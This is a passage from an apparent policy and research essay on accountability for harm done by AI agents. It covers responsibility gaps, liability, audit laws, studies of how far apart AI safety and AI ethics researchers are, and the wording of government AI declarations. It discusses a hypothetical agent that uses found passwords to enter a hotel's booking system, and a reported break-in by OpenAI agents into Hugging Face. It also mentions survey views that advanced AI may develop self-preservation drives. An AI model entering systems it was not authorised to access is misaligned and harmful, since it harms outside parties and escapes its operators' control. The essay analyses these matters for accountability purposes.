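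"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when people treat errors as natural hazards of software that nobody has to answer for. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, since even a carefully trained model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If it examines 1,000 patients and performs as promised, 60 of them get the wrong result. The developers can call all 60 errors expected, although people decided that 94 per cent was good enough. A legal limit on failures, such as one forbidden file in 1,000 tasks, could give developers the same excuse.

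People can also make a scapegoat of the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. It is more tempting with AI agents because people readily describe them as making choices. Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it directs attention away from the developers, owners and operators. They add that a company can also make a scapegoat of the user, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot.

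The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some also invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

These barriers can weaken. An error that once seemed inevitable starts to look negligent when programmers have a tool that would have caught it. Cooper and colleagues also point to unfair discrimination by AI systems. Computer scientists could have excused it as a bug or an unavoidable property of machine learning, but many treated it as a fault and worked on ways to correct it. Their work is encouraging, but correcting a fault is different from answering for it, because a fairer program does nothing for the people the old one turned down.

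### The responsibility gap and the decision to deploy

The barriers Nissenbaum describes mostly make it hard to identify the person responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine can learn, there may be no one responsible for what it does.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit either case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings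 since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Society must either give the machines up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

Unlike Matthias's lift, the model behind a present-day agent usually keeps the same weights while it works. The developer can therefore test the same model it sells, which gives it more control than the lift's manufacturer had, although the developer still cannot foresee every exposed password the agent might find on the internet.

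A common reply to Matthias is that somebody always chose to put the machine to work. He half accepts this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that a different point. It would be the main point for the hotel owner. Nobody told the agent to log in to her system, so it would be unfair to blame the developer or the employer as if they had broken in themselves. But they can be asked to answer for putting to work an agent that might do that.

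How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew or should have found out. If the developer's tests had shown the agent using other people's passwords in one task in 500, the developer would have known what kind of damage to expect, and would deserve blame for it even though it could not have named the hotel. If the developer had warned the employer and the employer still left the agent unsupervised, much of the blame would move to the employer.

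The reply is weakest when an agent does something nobody had seen before or had reason to test for. Matthias does seem to have found a gap in blame here, though it narrows with every incident. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, a frontier developer can hardly claim it never imagined an agent entering another company's systems.

Victims can be compensated even when no one can be blamed for the harm. Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his argument, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, a victim can recover her losses without showing that anyone was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour assigning strict liability to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, because otherwise victims bear their losses as bad luck.

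This could change a developer's incentives. Suppose 50,000 companies use the agent, and at one in every 1,000 of them it does £20,000 of damage to an outsider each year. That makes 50 incidents and £1 million of damage a year. A safeguard that would prevent 80 per cent of the incidents costs the developer £300,000 a year. The developer saves money by leaving it out if the victims bear the losses, but if the developer has to pay for the damage, the safeguard saves it £800,000 a year in compensation. No court has to establish who was to blame, although the incentive is weaker for harm too large for any company to compensate.

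### Audit laws and proposals on liability

In 2020, Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems during development. Internal auditors may see things that outsiders would miss, but they report to managers who probably want to release the product.

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification.

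An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, sets out how the audit would work. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

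This arrangement has all the parts of Bovens's definition, with the consequences left to the state's attorney general. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the publicity may worry developers more than the fine. A greater weakness is that auditors largely check whether developers followed safety frameworks the developers wrote themselves.

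This law would not help the hotel owner. It covers catastrophic risks, and the engrossed version does not require developers to report a week of cancelled bookings. Only the attorney general can sue under it, although the owner keeps any rights she has under other laws. Illinois has made large developers accountable to the state for their safety promises, but no more accountable to most of the people their agents might harm.

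The value of an audit also depends on the auditor. California's AB 1405, which provides for the registration of AI auditors, became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, says that the bill would set minimum standards for AI audits under state laws. Such standards would make it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent auditor, but they wouldn't require it to hire an auditor. Their effect on frontier developers therefore depends on whether California follows Illinois in requiring audits.

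At the federal level, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that provides for internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the companies have again imposed the duty on themselves.

A federal product-liability law could do more for the hotel owner, since it would make manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) did not include one in its December list of the leading proposals in Congress. Those proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory incident reports. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final law, and lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules. For now, the owner would have to rely on existing liability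 law.

### Transparency and scalable oversight

The OECD's AI Principles list accountability separately from transparency. Bovens explains that transparency gives a forum information it may need, but doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Consultation also differs from accountability. A developer that asked hotels for their views before releasing its agent would have let them influence its decision, but it would not yet have answered to anyone for the result. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) used "accountability" in a sense close to Bovens's when it described Senate Bill 53. Under that term it listed protection for whistleblowers, who can inform a forum, and a civil penalty, which is a consequence.

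Other writers use "accountability" far more broadly. Bovens cites Jonathan Koppell, who counts transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness as dimensions of accountability. By that definition, better control of a system could count as better accountability, much as better interpretability counts as better alignment when researchers include interpretability in alignment. Bovens objects that nobody can measure all these dimensions on one scale, which makes it very hard to establish whether an organisation is accountable.

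Scalable oversight, such as having one model help people check another's work, is harder to tell apart from accountability. Roytburg and Miller pair the two, but they describe accountability research as a search for the people and institutions responsible for harm, which suggests a difference.

Treating an AI model as the accountable party would repeat the mistake of blaming the bullet instead of the shooter. A supervisor can ask a model to explain what it did, question it, judge the answer and have it retrained, which resembles the relationship between forum and actor in Bovens's definition of accountability. But the model doesn't owe anyone an explanation in the way that a company does, and retraining repairs the model rather than penalising it.

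In practice, a developer can also have good oversight without being accountable. Suppose its monitors notice the break-in at the hotel within minutes and its engineers correct the model the same evening, but the company tells nobody. Its oversight has worked very well, but the owner still doesn't know who cancelled her bookings.

Oversight and accountability can still help each other. Good oversight produces records that a court can use, and a developer that expects to answer for its agents has a reason to pay for supervising them. A developer can also be accountable for the quality of its oversight, and would have trouble explaining its conduct if its staff could no longer follow what the model was doing. But a court could still order the developer to pay the hotel even if nobody at the company knows how to stop the agent from doing the same thing again.

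## How far apart the research communities are

Safety researchers do most of the work on scalable oversight, and ethics researchers do most of the work on accountability. If the two groups rarely read each other's work or collaborate, they could easily miss an overlap between their subjects. But distance alone would be weak evidence that they are working on different problems, because people can work on the same problem for years without meeting. Two studies of published papers have tried to measure the distance, but their data are less dramatic than their headline figures of 83.1 per cent and 95.4 per cent suggest.

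### Who writes papers with whom

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that appeared between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Two human annotators checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The final set had 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

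Keywords also decided which side a paper was on:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches).

A paper with a score of 1 was purely safety, one with a score of 0 was purely ethics, and anything in between was mixed. About 45 per cent of the papers were purely safety, 46 per cent purely ethics and 9.5 per cent mixed. Roytburg and Miller then scored each author by combining the scores of the author's papers.

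All five words appear on the keyword lists. "AI control" and "AI alignment research" count as safety keywords, while "AI governance", "algorithmic accountability" and "meaningful human control" count as ethics keywords. Transparency is on both lists in slightly different forms. The 9.5 per cent figure therefore partly measures how rarely papers use both vocabularies, and two papers can describe the same problem in different words.

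The main result is that 83.1 per cent of co-author links among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set joined people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller describe these people as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

### What the 83.1 per cent measures

That description cannot be right. Roytburg and Miller counted 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, 27 per cent as purely safety and 22 per cent as purely ethics. A pure author's papers are all in one field, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together. If the calculation had covered only pure authors, the result would have been 100 per cent by definition.

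The other published figures suggest what happened. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent stay within safety, and for ethics the figure is 68.2 per cent. If S, E and X are the numbers of links within safety, within ethics and across the divide, then

S / (S + X) = 0.735 and E / (E + X) = 0.682.

For every 100 links between safety and ethics, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Same-side links then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1 per cent. Because this matches the reported share, there can be no separate group of links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned every mixed author to one side, perhaps by which keywords were more common in the author's papers, but they do not state the rule.

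The 83.1 per cent means that about five in six co-authorship links join people who lean the same way. If the same authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to side, the figure would have been about 51 per cent. The difference is large, but it reflects a preference among people most of whom do some work on both sides.

Part of the difference comes from the method, because co-authors share the papers that determine their labels. Suppose two people have two papers each, one of which is a purely safety paper they wrote together. Even if their other papers are purely ethics, each person's average score is 0.5, so neither can lean towards ethics and they could hardly end up on opposite sides. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose author labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes the connection between shared papers and shared labels, so it can't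 correct for this. A fairer test would label each pair of authors by the papers they wrote without each other. The result would probably be lower than 83.1 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The reliance on a few prolific people is therefore a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide between safety and ethics.

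Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers. They look more like many small groups than a rival camp, which seems plausible for a field that includes lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists.

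The study leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much new safety work appears. It also doesn't count citations, so it could miss links between people who read each other's work closely but never publish together.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's communities. Their ethics set contains 1,775 papers, the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. Their safety set contains 1,780 papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

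A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how far the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, so the two scales together give four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text could not be obtained.

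| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of papers were disengaged from the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront it, while safety papers were more likely to combine the two. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never mentioned the other field. When safety papers did mention it, they usually did so in passing.

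"Disengagement" is a loaded term for a low score, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions. A paper on detecting corrupted data could score low simply because it has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Most papers in any science keep to their own subject, so without a comparison, such as the share of cardiology papers that discuss the aims of oncology, it is hard to tell whether 95.4 per cent is unusual.

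The scores also depend on the model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever it disagreed with them, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The second pair of numbers looks much better, but it no longer compares two independent judgements, since one judge had read the other's arguments.

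The check also included only 100 papers that the model had labelled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels were correct, the true error rate among disengaged papers could be as high as about 3 per cent. That would be roughly 100 misclassified papers, more than the 59 in the bridging group. Well over 90 per cent of papers would still be disengaged, so the broad finding would hold, but the comparisons between the rare modes are much less secure.

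### Shared topics and missing conversations

Safety and ethics papers can share a topic without mentioning each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both communities study unreliable benchmarks, the origins of training data, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They found facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions almost entirely in ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and hidden backdoors in models almost entirely in safety papers.

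Papers that engage with the other field do so mainly through value alignment. Methods for teaching models what people value appeared in about 25 per cent of bridging papers and 38 per cent of confrontational ones, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Moral reasoning appeared in nearly a third of papers in each engaged group and about 10 per cent of disengaged papers.

About a fifth of disengaged papers addressed technical robustness, a model's ability to keep working when someone attacks it or its inputs change, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones did. In their work on robustness, safety researchers test whether a model still performs well when its data changes, and some ethics researchers test whether it is still fair. These look like closely related problems that the two groups are solving separately.

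Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that papers in the three rarer modes often raise opaque automated decisions as a risk but seldom work on making systems more transparent. Between 3 and 10 per cent of these papers worked on transparency or interpretability, compared with 19 per cent of disengaged papers. The evidence that papers in the rarer modes raise opacity more often is weaker, because it comes from a category that also covers job losses, carbon emissions and gaps in liability. The differences were also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, the low share of practical transparency work is believable, since papers about the relation between two fields tend to be about values and policy.

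These papers were milder in tone than talk of a divide suggests. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded how papers in the three rarer modes treated particular risks and remedies. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71 per cent of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26 per cent and contested it in just over 1 per cent. People who write about the other field seem to object more to its priorities than to the risks it identifies.

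### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Some of the disagreement exists across AI research as a whole. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 9 per cent, or about ten people, worked on safety. Field did not count ethics researchers separately.

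Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

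These are clusters of correlated answers, so they don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about it.

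Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts:

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

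Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

Field's survey only weakly supports the view that ignorance explains the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the worry may come first. Field gave his respondents short texts to read, including one by Stuart Russell, and their opinions barely changed. Less than five minutes of reading can't replace knowing a field, but it might be expected to have some effect if ignorance were the main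 obstacle. About 40 per cent of the machine-learning experts also had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard but specialised topic in their own discipline.

The survey is more useful for explaining why people choose different words. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool will look for the danger in whoever uses it. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is a complaint about accountability. Someone who expects AI to become an agent with drives of its own will worry about control first. If that is right, people disagree about whether the five words describe one problem partly because they disagree about what AI systems will be like. The answers may have changed since the survey, because people now have far more experience with AI agents.

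### Training, money and membership

The communities also disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Participants were fairly close in how seriously they took four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills, but they differed more about methods. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines, and they valued studies with human participants less than did sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained of an obsession with scale and said careful work with ten people can teach a lot.

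Cost also discourages research with people. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI when a grant fell through. All the groups surveyed said they would value doing more research with people than they do now, so at least some of the distance between them comes from budgets and deadlines.

The survey probably understates the divide. Most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the communities together, and 77 of the 93 said they worked in more than one area. Even in this group, one interviewee said that the safety groups "have money and presence".

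This study is also the only one of the four that counts governance researchers separately, and it includes only 25. They thought the risks were more imminent than the technical and sociotechnical researchers did. Roytburg and Miller's keywords put most governance work under ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divide it between their two sets, and Field has no category for governance. So there is very little evidence about how far governance researchers are from either community. Both communities write about governance, but they use the word differently.

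How the safety field grew may also explain some of the distance. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and note the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a study of this history, describes safety practitioners as people generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", as quoted by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). *Studying People to Study AI* cites an earlier version of that study for the criticism that close ties to effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) made the field ideologically uniform and kept outsiders away.

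If this criticism is fair, a researcher could share the field's technical interests and still feel unwelcome because she didn't share its moral outlook. Researchers would then form separate networks even when they worked on the same problems. The field has since broadened to include work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

### The distraction dispute

The distraction argument is about both money and justice. As Roytburg and Miller report it, the neglected harms already fall disproportionately on marginalised people, who must wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

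Whether work on extinction risk distracts from present harms depends on where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. Suppose a donor who fears human extinction gives £1 million to research on loss of control. The gift takes money from work on present harms if he would otherwise have funded a study of discrimination in lending, but not if he would have given it to pandemic prevention. Politicians' attention is probably easier to divert than this donor's money, because a parliamentary committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. None of these studies tracks the money or the hearings, so they can't show how much distraction there is.

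Safety researchers can also accept that resources are limited and still argue that even a small chance of a disaster that kills billions may deserve more effort than a smaller harm that is certain. Their critics can reply that nobody knows the chance, and that a large enough imagined disaster would justify neglecting almost anything. Both points seem partly right, but neither is enough to determine how to divide money fairly. The distinction between present harms and distant risks has also become less clear. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they caused a present harm of a kind that safety researchers had studied in advance. The break-in doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes it harder to dismiss all research on uncontrolled agents as speculation.

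The counter-charge, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers make recommendations nobody can implement. An engineer told to make a model more just or inclusive may not know what to change in its training.

The complaint that ethics research is hard to turn into code is unfair to much of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers as work on fairness measures 370 times, and datasheets and model cards also came out of ethics research. The complaint is also strange coming from people who want to align AI with human values, which are no easier to turn into code. Some recommendations aren't meant for engineers at all. If a researcher concludes that the police should not use facial recognition, a legislature can ban its use without anyone changing a model. The complaint is fair when a paper asks developers for justice but gives them no way to tell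 whether they have achieved it.

### Defining AI safety as the prevention of all harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to end much of this dispute by redefining "AI safety". On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation would then be safety research in the same sense as research on AI takeover.

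They know that many people use the term more narrowly, either for catastrophic harm from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering. They ask which definition would be best, and judge each one by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether it helps to reduce harm.

The research communities' work overlaps in part because most technical safety research uses existing models and isn't tied to any particular size of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. The permanent loss of democracy, for instance, would be an extreme form of the damage misinformation researchers already study.

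They argue that a narrow definition of safety makes it harder to reduce harm because it keeps useful people out. If two teams ran the same experiment on a present-day model, only the team that linked its result to future catastrophes would count as doing safety research, and that would usually be the team that already believed in them. A narrow definition might also let a company talk about safety while resisting rules on the harm its products do now.

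Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the concern that catastrophic risks would get less attention in a broader field. They argue that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and that a field that judged projects on their merits would still put this work first if it prevented more harm than other work.

The reply assumes that the broader field would judge projects on their merits, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini are comparing an ideal version of their own proposal with flawed versions of the alternatives. A broad field could be just as biased, perhaps towards harms that are easy to measure or towards whichever group had more votes on a funding panel. People would also have to compare a small reduction in the chance of extinction with a large reduction in wrongful loan refusals, with no agreed way to do so. Medicine manages with separate specialists for heart disease and cancer,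 although they are all trying to keep people alive.

Their practical proposals are easier to accept than the definition. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places and advise the same politicians, and they want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams. The first two could help even if the communities remain distinct. Merging teams might improve cooperation, or the larger group's concerns might crowd out the smaller one's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in keeping independent lines of research for a similar reason.

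Even this broad definition leaves out part of what the five words cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI are not naturally questions about harm. They say research on transparency can be valuable even if it prevents no harm, because people may deserve to understand decisions about them. They also think proposals on accountability aim mainly at justice for people AI has already harmed.

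## Which words governments and politicians choose

Philosophers such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini can argue for the definition they think best, but diplomats need wording that governments with different aims will all accept. Governments that accept the same word may agree on what it means, or they may each interpret it differently.

### Four summit declarations

Since 2023, governments have issued declarations at four international summits on AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. All five words appear in the text.

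The Bletchley text ties control to alignment. The countries warned that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the EU AI Act contains the same phrase. "Relating to" could mean that people lose control of a system because it doesn't do what they intend, or only that the two problems often occur together. The contrast with misuse favours the first reading, since a misused system does what somebody intends. The countries did not specify whose intent they meant.

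The countries also connected transparency and accountability with control. They encouraged developers to be transparent about, and accountable for, their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control. If disclosure by companies does prevent such issues, progress on transparency is also progress on control, as the strong form of the one-problem claim implies. The countries hoped it would, but offered no evidence.

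The later declarations contain fewer of the five words. The table shows how many times each word occurs in the main text, excluding titles, annexes and lists of countries, and adds two other words for comparison.

| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Transparency | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
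| Accountability | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The declaration uses "governance" only for what states and institutions do, such as making their frameworks compatible. The leaders also attached a separate statement on safety science and noted a set of commitments on frontier AI, so this use of "governance" doesn't show that they had stopped worrying about control.

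The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) describes transparency as something public-interest AI projects should support and as a subject for further work. It uses the verb "align" twice, both times about the participants' own governance efforts and future actions rather than AI systems. It gives more space to access, jobs, energy and the danger of market concentration. Reuters reported that neither the US nor Britain signed. The US gave no immediate reason, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would only join initiatives in its national interest.

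Both countries endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as did China and Russia. The declaration, which has 89 endorsers, contains none of the five words. The Bletchley countries had written about safety, while the New Delhi endorsers recognised the importance of security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, considers this close to the Trump administration's positions.

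The subject of each summit probably explains the choice of words better than the size of the group does. Larger groups didn't always agree on less, since Bletchley included China and used all five words, while a group of eleven without China used only one at Seoul. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France held an action summit and India an impact summit, and each got a text on roughly the subject it had chosen. The disappearance of "control" is therefore poor evidence that governments thought the problem solved or unimportant.

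Counting words works for four short texts because a reader can check every use. In bills and hearings, a simple search would often mistake other uses of the words for concern about how AI systems behave. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, uses "control" in a definition of affiliated companies, where it means power over a business. In December 2026, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might struggle with "achieving this alignment", by which he meant matching their bills to a White House framework.

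### New names for the institutes and for AI

The move from "safety" to "security" had already reached government institutes. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised such standards would no longer limit innovators.

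Both governments dropped the word "safety", but for different reasons. Kyle narrowed the subject to severe harm, whereas Lutnick objected to restrictions on companies. The British institute still does work that safety researchers would recognise as theirs, including its simulation of how well one model monitors another. The change was more substantial for ethics researchers, because the government explicitly put bias outside the institute's focus. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the opposite, a broad definition of safety.

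A government can also drop a function and bring it back. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the federal government would examine frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the scheme but complained that the administration had discovered the need to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", as Newsday reported. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind the scheme. This was a demand for officials to share information with the public, whereas demands for transparency usually concern what companies keep from officials.

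On 29 September, in *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows. He said the new term better captures the technology's promise. According to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he also hoped to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. He may not succeed, since a poll that the law firm Crowell & Moring cites in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) found that 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

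In the order, "Super Intelligence" covers the same systems that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. A spam filter could therefore qualify, although it is nothing like Bostrom's superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which presumably would not cover spam filters. His bill and a federal report therefore use nearly the same word for very different things. The order also asks for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days.

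The US and China use different names for their new talks on AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments can hold the same talks under different names, so long as they agree on which systems they are discussing.

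### The White House accord

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and creates no legal duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording, in which each company agrees to have:

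- internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models don't hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that somebody fixes any faults
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports

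Alignment here is something for companies to monitor. The only target is that the technology "behaves as intended", presumably by the company. The forty colleagues in the travel case would have no grounds to object under this wording if the developer had intended the agent to search every folder it could open.

"Controls" has a different history, in accounting, where "internal controls" are the procedures that stop an organisation's staff from stealing money or misreporting it. Such procedures govern people as well as machines. A rule that two engineers must approve every test of a new model is an internal control, even if neither of them could stop the model once the test had begun. A company could therefore truthfully report excellent controls even if nobody could control its model. The accord seems intended to cover both procedures and control of the model itself, since it also asks companies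 to prevent hacking, but an auditor who checks procedures will not necessarily find out whether the off switch works.

The auditor and the board committee introduce a limited kind of accountability, because the forum that receives the reports is part of the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help, but Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

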